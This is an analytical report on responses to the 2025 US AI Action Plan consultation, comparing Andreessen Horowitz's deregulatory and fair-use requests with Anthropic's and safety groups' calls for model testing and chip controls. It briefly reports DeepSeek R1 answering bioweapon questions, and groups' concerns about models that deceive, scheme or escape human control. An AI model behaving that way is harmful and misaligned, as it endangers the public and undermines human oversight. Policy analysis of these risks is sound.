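# Andreessen Horowitz and the safety-focused submissions to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

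## The White House request and who answered it

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 steps for federal agencies, intended to keep the United States ahead of other countries, above all China, in artificial intelligence. Before writing it, officials asked the public for advice through a federal notice called a request for information (RFI). More than 10,000 people and organisations replied, including Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. a16z wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI law from the states, and to punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies build it. Anthropic and several policy groups wanted the government to test powerful models and to keep advanced chips away from China.

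### How the request arose

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The technology journalist Casey Newton described its provisions as light guardrails in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, while Trump's officials wrote that the order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI".

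Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to produce an action plan. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Trump also told officials to review the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new policy. The order therefore set the plan's direction before anyone outside government had commented on it.

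The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for public comment on 6 February through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). Officials wrote that the plan would set priorities for American dominance and "ensure that unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". Anyone could comment on any AI policy subject until the end of 15 March, including companies, universities, and state, local and tribal governments. The suggested topics included chips, energy, open-source development, intellectual property, export controls, national defence and "risks". The word "safety" appeared once in the list, in reference to technical standards.

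Respondents could tell from that aim which arguments officials would welcome, and Vice President Vance made this clearer on 11 February, when he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, opened the company's submission with a line from the executive order and gave its proposals titles such as "the Freedom to Innovate" and "the Freedom to Learn". In its *Response* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic, by Platformer's account, presented its worries about AI as matters of national security. Newton also counted a single use of the word "safety" in OpenAI's submission. That is a little unfair, since the word occurs three times, once in the name of a government institute and twice in a line about standards and regulators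 abroad, but OpenAI did largely avoid it. Because the submissions were written to persuade the administration, they are better evidence of what each organisation thought it could win in March 2025 than of everything it believed.

### What a comment could do

OSTP first put the number of comments at 8,755, as the law firm Mintz reported on 21 March in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). The government had not yet released any of them, and press coverage drew on submissions that respondents had published themselves. On 24 April, NITRD, the federal coordination office for computing research that had collected the comments, posted the full set on its website. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* (2025) contains 10,068 responses. This total is higher than the March count even though the office had removed duplicates and off-topic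 messages, so the March count must have been incomplete.

Comments of this kind are advisory. Courts can strike down a binding federal regulation if the agency that wrote it ignored serious objections, but OSTP had no such duty here and did not have to reply to anyone. It promised only that comments would be "taken into consideration". It also did not treat them as votes, and a paragraph from a private citizen had the same formal standing as Google's 12 pages or OpenAI's 15, the maximum length.

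Every respondent also had to agree that the government could reuse its text in the plan without attribution. A resemblance between a passage of the plan and a request is therefore weak evidence that the request caused it, because officials may already have held the view or many respondents may have asked for the same thing. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser who helped to write the plan, thanked the commenters and described their input as essential, but he did not say which comments had changed the plan, or how.

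### The respondents

Anthropic answered early, on 6 March. It builds and sells frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so it was asking for government attention to its own products as well as its competitors'. a16z owns stakes in companies that build models, and in many more that build on other firms' models, but it builds none itself. It speaks for what it calls "Little Tech", meaning startups as opposed to large established companies. Three of its policy and legal staff summarised the firm's submission on 14 March in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025).

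Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, also filed on 14 March. Other policy groups that filed included the Center for AI Policy, the Future of Life Institute and two Washington research centres, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). These groups were only loosely aligned with each other and with Anthropic. According to a roundup in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, CNAS sided with Anthropic on chip smuggling, but both CNAS and CSET argued that the US should stay at the forefront of freely downloadable models, a position more often associated with a16z and Meta.

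OpenAI, Google and Meta each asked for some of what the two camps wanted. OpenAI, which filed on 13 March, proposed that companies volunteer to work with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute, which would test models on secure federal premises. In return, companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. This put OpenAI close to a16z on state law and to Anthropic on government testing, though OpenAI wanted participation to stay "purely voluntary". Google, which filed the same day, wanted a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and regulators to concentrate on particular applications of AI. It also argued that developers should not be held responsible for what customers do with their models, but it was willing to work with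 governments on standards for national-security risks. Meta did not publish its submission but gave it to Platformer. Most of it defends releasing models for anyone to download, which makes Meta the closest of the three to a16z.

### The terms they argued in

Meta wanted to protect open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up most of it. If the developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. Startups can then build products without depending on a supplier, but the model is also available to people the developer would never have chosen to supply. Platformer pointed out that researchers had used Meta's Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta's submission did not mention. Meta and a16z call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative,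 which maintains a definition of the term, says Meta's restrictions on Llama disqualify it. Meta's commitment to open models has since wavered. Its Muse Spark model is proprietary, and Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was turning back to open models with Glimmer, a smaller series trained on Muse Spark's outputs.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject, was under debate because state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, by the count Lehane used, and technology companies feared having to follow dozens of different sets of rules. An organisation of state legislators disagreed, Mintz reported, telling OSTP that the states had built up expertise where the federal government had little, and that Washington could learn from their laws. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only an act of Congress can preempt state law.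 A White House plan could recommend preemption or pressure the states in other ways, but could not itself override their laws.

Fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, raises a similar difficulty. Judges apply it case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. AI developers train models on large amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright, and in early 2025 courts were hearing several lawsuits over whether that was lawful. OpenAI argued that its models extract patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public. Google said licensing would involve "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations". Meta went furthest and asked for an executive order declaring training on public data to be fair use, as PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic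 and Others Want* reported. Such an order would state the administration's view but would not bind a judge. On the other side, more than 400 film-makers and actors, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licences, as other industries do.

Export controls are federal rules that require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The most important of these goods for AI are advanced chips, because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of them and American firms design the best ones. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls with the "AI diffusion" rule, which was meant to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: fewer than 20 could import American AI chips without a cap, most faced limits, and China and a few others were shut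 out. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared what the large companies wanted done with the rule. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, Google disliked the whole rule because of the burden on American cloud companies, and Anthropic wanted parts of it tightened. OpenAI's position on controls was mixed, since Lehane also suggested extending the ban on sales to China to more kinds of chip and coordinating a worldwide ban on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

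### DeepSeek R1

The submissions repeatedly mention R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed nearly as well as the leading American systems, and its weights were free to download.

Lehane thought R1 was noteworthy mainly as "a gauge of the state of this competition". He rated its abilities as at best equal to those of several American models, but inferred that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and that state AI laws and limits on training data would shrink it further. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies had no fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise took R1 as a warning about what happens when a country fails to put competitiveness first. Meta was concerned that R1 was free to download. It argued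 that export controls on open models would leave DeepSeek to set the standard on which the rest of the world builds.

Anthropic cited the same free download, R1, as a reason for testing. Its staff had asked the model questions about biological weapons, and it answered most of them, even when the wording made a malicious purpose plain. Anthropic argued that a more capable model could later appear on the open internet with equally weak safeguards, and that the government should be able to examine it quickly. It did not claim that R1 was itself a danger to national security.

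All of these arguments assume that China was close behind. DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence for any of the proposed remedies. American companies, for example, were also training on copyrighted work while lawsuits over it were undecided, so a Chinese advantage in access to data can hardly explain how DeepSeek caught up. Casey Newton of Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that paying for data would immediately lose the race, and noted that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for these policies before anyone had heard of DeepSeek. (Newton disclosed that his partner worked at Anthropic and that *The New York Times*, for which he co-hosts a podcast, was suing OpenAI.) Anthropic offered more specific evidence in the form of a test result, but it had run the test itself on a competitor's model.

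### The Action Plan as a document

The plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July 2025. CSET noted that its authors were Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. It is 23 pages long, and *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (Steakin, 2025) put the number of federal actions in it at over 90.

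The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" is the largest, with 15 headings that cover regulation, open models, the workforce, scientific research and the government's own use of AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, including permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven, including exports to allies, controls on chips, and the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks.

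Under each heading, a few paragraphs of reasoning lead to a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", most of which name the agency responsible. The text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), for instance, recommends that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau study the effect of AI on jobs with data they already collect. The actions are typically this modest, and Hyperdimensional describes them as ones that agencies can take with existing money and legal powers over the next one to three years.

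The plan is therefore not a law or regulation, so companies cannot violate it and no one can sue to enforce it. An agency can carry out a recommendation only under authority Congress has already given it. Anything beyond that authority, such as preempting state law or amending the Copyright Act, needs a new statute. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the plan's release, and those do bind federal agencies. The rest of the plan depended on later action by the agencies, Congress and the courts.

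## What Andreessen Horowitz asked for

Andreessen Horowitz organised its submission around three requests: federal leadership on AI law, rules on harmful uses of AI instead of its development, and public funding for the computing power and data that startups lack. The firm also asked the government to declare that training on copyrighted work is lawful. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave copyright only two sentences in their public summary, but the full submission, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, used much stronger language.

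### A national market for models

Developers sell the same model in every state, and models matter to national security and foreign relations, so Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the federal government, "not individual states", must regulate the market for them. States would still police harmful conduct within their borders. Perault (2025) added in *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* that Congress should lead.

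Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had already given the practical reason in an interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). He called the release of DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment" and said the country could not respond to it if companies had to follow different laws in different states. The same broadcast mentioned two state laws that help show which laws the firm would leave to the states and which it would not. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised use by AI, is close to the kind of law a16z would leave to them. Colorado's law, then due to take effect in 2026, put duties on the people who build AI by requiring developers of high-risk systems to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The distinction is not clear-cut, however, because discrimination is a harm too, and Colorado's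 legislators could reasonably have said that they were policing it.

The word "preemption" does not appear in the summary, but the firm wanted Washington to preempt state rules on AI development, according to the notes for Politico's *How should states regulate AI?*, a March 2025 podcast episode with Perault. Congress and the states later fought over the proposal.

### The argument against development rules

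The firm's case for limiting regulation to harms begins with the claim that startups drive American leadership in technology. Ramaswamy and colleagues cited Edison and Ford, and the more than 5,000 American AI startups that received funding between 2013 and 2023. They also wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups. This is true only if Google's Gemini models do not count as cutting-edge and if OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups, although investors already valued each at tens of billions of dollars or more. "Little Tech" in this argument includes both companies with no lawyer and companies with a frontier model.

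The firm then argued that the cost of complying with regulation falls hardest on small companies. A large platform can hand a reporting requirement to its legal department, while some startups have no lawyer on staff. This is plausible, but the summary contains no figures for it. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (December 2025), a reply to a later federal request for comments, the firm was still asking the government to pay for research on how proposed rules affect startups compared with established companies. The argument is also weak against a rule that applies only to the largest developers.

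Andreessen Horowitz next claimed that the law already covers harm done with AI. It compared AI to the computer, arguing that the law forbids using one to hurt somebody but does not dictate how to build one. Statutes on fraud, consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI, and a defendant cannot escape them by saying that software did the work. The firm said legislators should fill any gaps prosecutors find. Its comparison is selective, since governments do regulate how companies make cars and medicines.

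If all of this is right, rules on development heavily burden the firms that matter most and protect people very little, because the rules do not directly stop anyone from defrauding a customer. This conclusion is strongest for the everyday harms on Andreessen Horowitz's list and weaker for any harm so large that punishing the culprit afterwards would do little to make up for it.

### The National AI Competitiveness Institute

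a16z was not against government involvement as such. Its most specific proposal for public spending was a National AI Competitiveness Institute, which would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Perault gave the fullest description three days after the firm published its summary. The institute would supply cloud computing to startups, researchers and government agencies. It would also connect developers with organisations that measure how well models perform, and give them access to data that federal agencies already hold. Anyone who took federal research money would have to publish their data in formats suitable for training AI. Perault justified this with another comparison to China, whose developers, he wrote, appear to train on a broader range of data.

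The testing would be a service for developers. Perault expected young companies to want feedback to help them improve their products. He did not suggest that the institute check models for danger before release.

In December 2025, nine months after first proposing the institute, Andreessen Horowitz repeated the proposal and specified a size of about 10,000 advanced GPUs, the chips used to train models, at public universities or national laboratories. That would be generous for a university research group, but it is far fewer than the leading companies use. Other commenters wanted something similar. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis of all the comments by the think tank Institute for Progress, a common request was for money for the National AI Research Resource, an existing federal scheme meant to give academics and startups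 computing power.

As a precedent, Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed to the federally funded supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, which they credited with the first web browser. (Its Mosaic browser of 1993 made the web popular, but Tim Berners-Lee had written the first one in 1990.)

For the rest of the investment plan, Perault wanted vouchers for cloud computing, a larger power grid, prizes for technical breakthroughs, and training for workers who label the examples that models learn from. He also wanted simpler government purchasing, noting that startups need past experience to win federal contracts but can only get that experience from earlier contracts.

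### Open models and the firm's own stake

Ramaswamy and colleagues mentioned open-source models in only one sentence, where they wrote that the United States should continue to support them because they lower barriers to entry and provide transparency. The full submission contained at least one formal recommendation on the subject. The Open Source Initiative noted that the Institute for Progress's database listed this recommendation as "Signal government support for Open Source AI". It was one of 156 recommendations on open source, from 123 organisations.

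The summary mentions neither chip export controls nor catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Because the summary is much shorter than the submission, these omissions are only weak evidence that the full text leaves the topics out too. The omission of export controls also isn't evidence that the firm is indifferent to them, since its policy staff discussed them in a later Andreessen Horowitz podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*.

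Andreessen Horowitz has a direct financial interest in nearly everything it asked for, because lower compliance costs, subsidised computing and free training data would all raise the value of companies it partly owns. This does not make its arguments wrong. The firm was open about its investments in 2023, when the US Copyright Office asked for views on AI. *Comments of a16z* (2023) says that the firm invests in startups that build AI or rely on it, and that it wanted the technology to "remain both lawful to create and open to use". In its December 2025 filing, the firm described itself as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". The March 2025 summary is less direct. It says the firm "stands firmly on the side of Little Tech", and leaves the list of investments to a link in the legal notice at the bottom.

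### The request on copyright

Anthropic left copyright out of its submission, although authors were already suing it. a16z called access to training data "the most important factor in determining global AI leadership", according to PYMNTS, and accused "legacy media companies" of "waging war" on its use. The firm argued that an "aggressive" reading of copyright law would put American developers at a significant disadvantage against countries with looser rules, such as China. a16z asked the government to clarify that existing law permits training, and asked the Justice Department to file statements of interest in the pending lawsuits. In these briefs, the government gives its view of a case to which it is not a party.

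The firm suggested that those briefs argue that training is fair use because it is "transformative", takes no more data than necessary, and "poses no risk to the market for the original work". "Transformative" is the courts' term for a use with a new purpose or character. Under the Copyright Act, judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the original's market. The firm addressed every factor except the nature of the work. Its claim about the market was the boldest, because it denied any risk.

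OpenAI, Google and Meta also defended fair use in their submissions, and Axios' *AI firms push to use copyrighted content freely* (2025) reported that AI companies wanted executive or legislative action to guarantee it. The request also had support from Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who has long defended copying of this kind. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), he told officials that the government must be ready to act if the courts ruled against fair use.

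### The replies of publishers and artists

The 400 Hollywood signatories aimed their letter at OpenAI and Google, but their objection applies equally to a16z. They argued that AI companies should negotiate licences, and said that 2.3 million American jobs and more than $229 billion in annual wages were at stake, as PYMNTS reported. They overstated their opponents' position when they accused the two companies of wanting to "remove all legal protections". OpenAI and Google were asking for a broad reading of an existing exception.

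News/Media Alliance (2025), the trade group for newspaper and magazine publishers, made a commercial argument for a plan that would respect intellectual property and support voluntary licensing in a free market. It pointed out that most American rights holders are individuals or small and medium-sized businesses. This was awkward for a16z, which claimed to speak for small companies, because the costs of its proposal would fall partly on other small companies.

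Dozens of newspapers owned by Alden, an investment firm, ran an editorial responding to the comparison with China, the Columbia Journalism Review noted. They argued that protecting owners' rights "is precisely what distinguishes the United States from communist China", as quoted in Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025). The editorial appeals to principle and does not dispute that Chinese developers might gain an advantage from free data.

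Copyright drew more comments than any other subject in the consultation. The Institute for Progress found that individuals wrote 9,313 of the submissions, and that about 95% of those were about AI and copyright, with many focused on the effect on artists. Over 90% of the individual comments were very short and negative in tone.

### From the Action Plan to the first rulings

The White House took neither side in the dispute over training data in its July 2025 Action Plan. Commentators at Georgetown Law said the plan gave Silicon Valley much of what it wanted but "entirely neglects" the lawsuits over training data. That left the question to the courts, where two federal judges in San Francisco had ruled a month earlier.

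In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". He did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but mainly because the plaintiffs had argued their case badly. He thought companies would usually have to pay. He reasoned that a model can flood the market with new books and so weaken the incentive to write, even if none of those books copies an existing one. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. Alsup had rejected much the same argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

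a16z's claim that training poses no risk to the market fits Alsup's reasoning and fails under Chhabria's. The Copyright Office had leaned towards Chhabria's view in a report of May 2025. The administration did take a side in March 2026, when it recommended AI legislation to Congress and stated that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It also encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing systems, while advising it not to legislate on when a licence is required.

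### The Justice Department's filing

On 1 September 2026, the government did what a16z had asked for when the U.S. Department of Justice submitted its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) to Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Stein is hearing the combined lawsuits of *The New York Times*, other publishers and authors against OpenAI. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, a law firm's briefing, describes the statement as apparently the first direct federal intervention in the AI training cases.

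The government's lawyers divided OpenAI's conduct into collecting works, training on them and producing outputs, and asked the judge to consider training by itself. Most of their argument depends on that separation:

- **Purpose.** A newspaper article exists to inform or entertain readers. Training turns a copy of it into numbers from which a model learns vocabulary, syntax and knowledge, so the purpose is different.
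- **Amount.** Developers copy whole works, but what matters is how much of them reaches the public, and training alone shows the public nothing.
- **Market.** Copyright protects an author's expression and does not protect authors from competition. A new article on the same subject may take readers from the *Times*, but unless it copies protected expression it is no substitute in the legal sense.

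The lawyers attacked Chhabria's dilution theory, noting that he had developed it without briefing from the parties. They wrote that the novelist Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and that under Chhabria's theory she would have owed him money every time she published.

The U.S. Department of Justice was more careful than a16z about harm to the market. The firm had denied any risk, while the department denied only harm "in the relevant sense", which leaves room for publishers to lose a good deal of business. The two are closer on policy. The department warned that foreign rivals would gain and that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, which is the Little Tech argument applied to copyright. It declined to say whether a licensing system would be workable or would threaten the industry's existence.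 OpenAI's submission had been far less cautious on that point.

IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* pointed out that the government took no position in the filing on two expensive issues: how companies acquire and store their data, and outputs that reproduce protected text. Anthropic's settlement arose from how it had acquired its books.

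Sag called the filing "a huge victory for OpenAI" and agreed with most of it, but he thought its separation of training from output was "a little bit too categorical". If a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels reliably produced close copies of them, he argued, it would be artificial to judge the training without looking at the output. He would analyse the two separately but consider how a developer handles outputs when judging the training. This seems the better view, and it would do the large developers little harm, since their models rarely reproduce a work in ordinary use. Sag filed a brief on OpenAI's side himself, so he is not neutral.

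Neither the resemblance between the request and the filing nor a16z's access to the White House shows that the firm prompted the filing. In Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), current and former aides described the firm as regularly the first outside call that senior White House officials make on AI. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also pressed the government to support fair use, the two documents are nearly eighteen months apart, and Sag noted that he and others had been making much of the legal argument for well over a decade.

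### The Third Circuit and the OpenAI case

On 29 September 2026, four weeks after the filing, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal rulings to train an AI legal search tool. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the use was not fair because Ross had used the material for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with its owner. Ross had pointed the court to the Justice Department's statement, but Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, as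 Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported.

Both sides of the wider dispute thought the decision important. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed it for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance wrote in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had done "a disservice to fair use". The ruling does not bind Judge Stein, whose court is in a different circuit, and a chatbot competes less directly with a newspaper than one legal search tool does with another. Still, the first developer to lose on appeal was a startup sued by a large incumbent, which gives some support to a16z's view that copyright liability is especially dangerous for small companies.

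According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the news organisations in the OpenAI case have asked Judge Stein to reject the fair-use defence, arguing that the technology companies want to copy entire articles freely. OpenAI responded on 30 October by publishing extracts from 20 supporting briefs, including the government's. The venture capital firm among the contributors listed in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) is Khosla Ventures, not a16z. OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which supported neither side. The foundation thought the training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's fetching of web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably was not. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works and, as of 2 November 2026, were still waiting for a ruling.

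## What Anthropic and the safety groups asked for

Anthropic (2025) based its requests to the White House on a forecast that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", while Trump was still in office. It defined powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every digital interface that a human worker uses. Such a system would also reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and machinery through digital connections. In the summary on its website, Anthropic was firmer, expecting such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". It gave no probability in either text.

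Anthropic asked for government testing of models, tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI laboratories, more electricity, wider use of AI by federal agencies, and closer tracking of AI's economic effects. It went into the most detail on testing and chips.

### Government testing

In March 2025 the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the main federal team testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. It had no regulatory powers and relied on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Platformer described it that month as "currently being gutted". Anthropic asked the administration to keep the institute and build on the agreements.

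Anthropic also wanted NIST to work with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to write national-security evaluations. The government would need classified computing to run them, because testers may have to check a model's answers about weapons against secret information.

Anthropic wrote that the government first needed the means to produce and judge evidence about critical risks to national security, and that developers, including Anthropic, should then have to test their systems if the evidence showed such risks. This order is reasonable, but Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide, and a developer that declines a voluntary test produces no evidence.

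Anthropic's submission reported two findings of its own. The first was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in internal tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes. The second was that R1 readily answered harmful questions. A model that refuses nothing but knows little is not very dangerous, so Anthropic worried about a future model with Claude's abilities and R1's weak safeguards.

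### Chips and the 1,700-chip threshold

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for sale in China. The H20 calculates more slowly than Nvidia's H100, which kept it outside the export controls, but its memory is faster. A model writes its answer in small pieces, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each piece, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in its own submission that the H20's memory moves 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and 1.6 for the best Chinese chip, and that the H20 runs trained models about 20% faster than the H100. Fast text generation also helps in training, because developers train reasoning models by having them write out many attempts at a problem. Anthropic called the H20's exemption a loophole and asked Trump to close it.

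Anthropic's other chip proposals dealt with smuggling through third countries. It wanted any country at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The country would agree to align its export rules with American ones, act against smuggling to China, and stop its companies working with the Chinese military.

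Anthropic also wanted to lower the Diffusion Rule's threshold for orders that needed no licence. Buyers in the middle tier of countries could order fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the rule's caps. Thirty buyers ordering 1,699 chips each could therefore acquire 50,970 chips, at a cost of about $1.2 billion, without any official reviewing an order. That total is just above the number at which Anthropic wanted to require an agreement between governments. IFP made the same calculation with 60 shell companies and about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. These calculations show what the rule permitted, but not that a smuggler could actually have obtained so many scarce chips unnoticed. Anthropic proposed no new figure and left the choice to the government's End-User Review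 Committee.

Finally, it asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. IFP noted that one shipment of smuggled AI chips was worth almost twice the bureau's enforcement budget.

### The other four requests

Anthropic tied laboratory security to export controls, since anyone who steals a model gets the product of chips they were not allowed to buy. It asked for channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and NIST standards for the data centres where companies train and run models. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, about 4% of American grid capacity according to a forum summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*. It expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by then. Anthropic said federal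 agencies should find every task in which employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. It wanted the Census Bureau to ask households and businesses more about their use of AI, and the White House to study how AI might change the tax base. Like a16z, Anthropic had money at stake, because it sells AI to federal agencies and competes with the Chinese developers that chip controls hold back.

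### How the policy groups differed

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, came closest to Anthropic but was less attached to AISI itself. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) said officials could restructure, move or replace AISI as long as some federal centre kept doing its work. IAPS wanted the National Security Agency to write classified tests of hacking ability, and the National Nuclear Security Administration to write tests on nuclear and radiological weapons. It also named dangers that Anthropic had left out, including models that deceive or scheme and models that automate AI research.

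The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) supported export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip and proposed a study of location checks, in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. In response to claims that DeepSeek's success proved the controls had failed, IAPS attributed that success to the weak first version of the controls, from 2022, and expected the later ones to have more effect over time. It wrote that AI companies already use an estimated 60–80% of their computing power to serve users, so a Chinese company short of chips must choose between doing research and serving customers.

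Americans for Responsible Innovation made 26 recommendations and was more willing to put conditions on companies. It wanted any laboratory with a state-of-the-art model and a federal contract to demonstrate robust safeguards against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence agencies would offer laboratories simulated break-ins, which would be voluntary for most but required for sensitive contracts. Attaching conditions to federal contracts needs no new law, but it would not reach developers that have none. The group also wanted to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule, using chip allowances to reward countries that make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

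The Institute for Progress described itself as a think tank focused on innovation policy, and is not a safety group (IFP 2025). It agreed with a16z on open models, proposing prizes for American ones and free hosting on federal computers, but made an exception for models with abilities in fields such as hacking and biotechnology that favour attackers over defenders. It still sided with Anthropic on the H20 and wanted AISI to have an explicit national-security mission. Its most original idea was that when officials tightened an export control, they should exempt chips with features such as location reporting, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build in those features.

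Two other groups went further than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. The institute wanted a law requiring every advanced system to have an off-switch that would trip automatically when the system behaved dangerously and that a person would have to reset. It also wanted companies to report critical security incidents within 72 hours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of more powerful AI, was the most open about its reasons. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* presents AI as an existential risk to humanity. MIRI also recommended coordinating with China, which fit poorly with the administration's aim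 of dominance.

### Safety as national security

Anthropic's submission uses the word "safety" only in the names of government institutes and the title of a report it cites. Platformer compared the company to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter. Anthropic came closest to addressing the fear that people might lose control of AI with a proposal, near the end of its security list, to study how to keep "sufficient control" over highly independent models.

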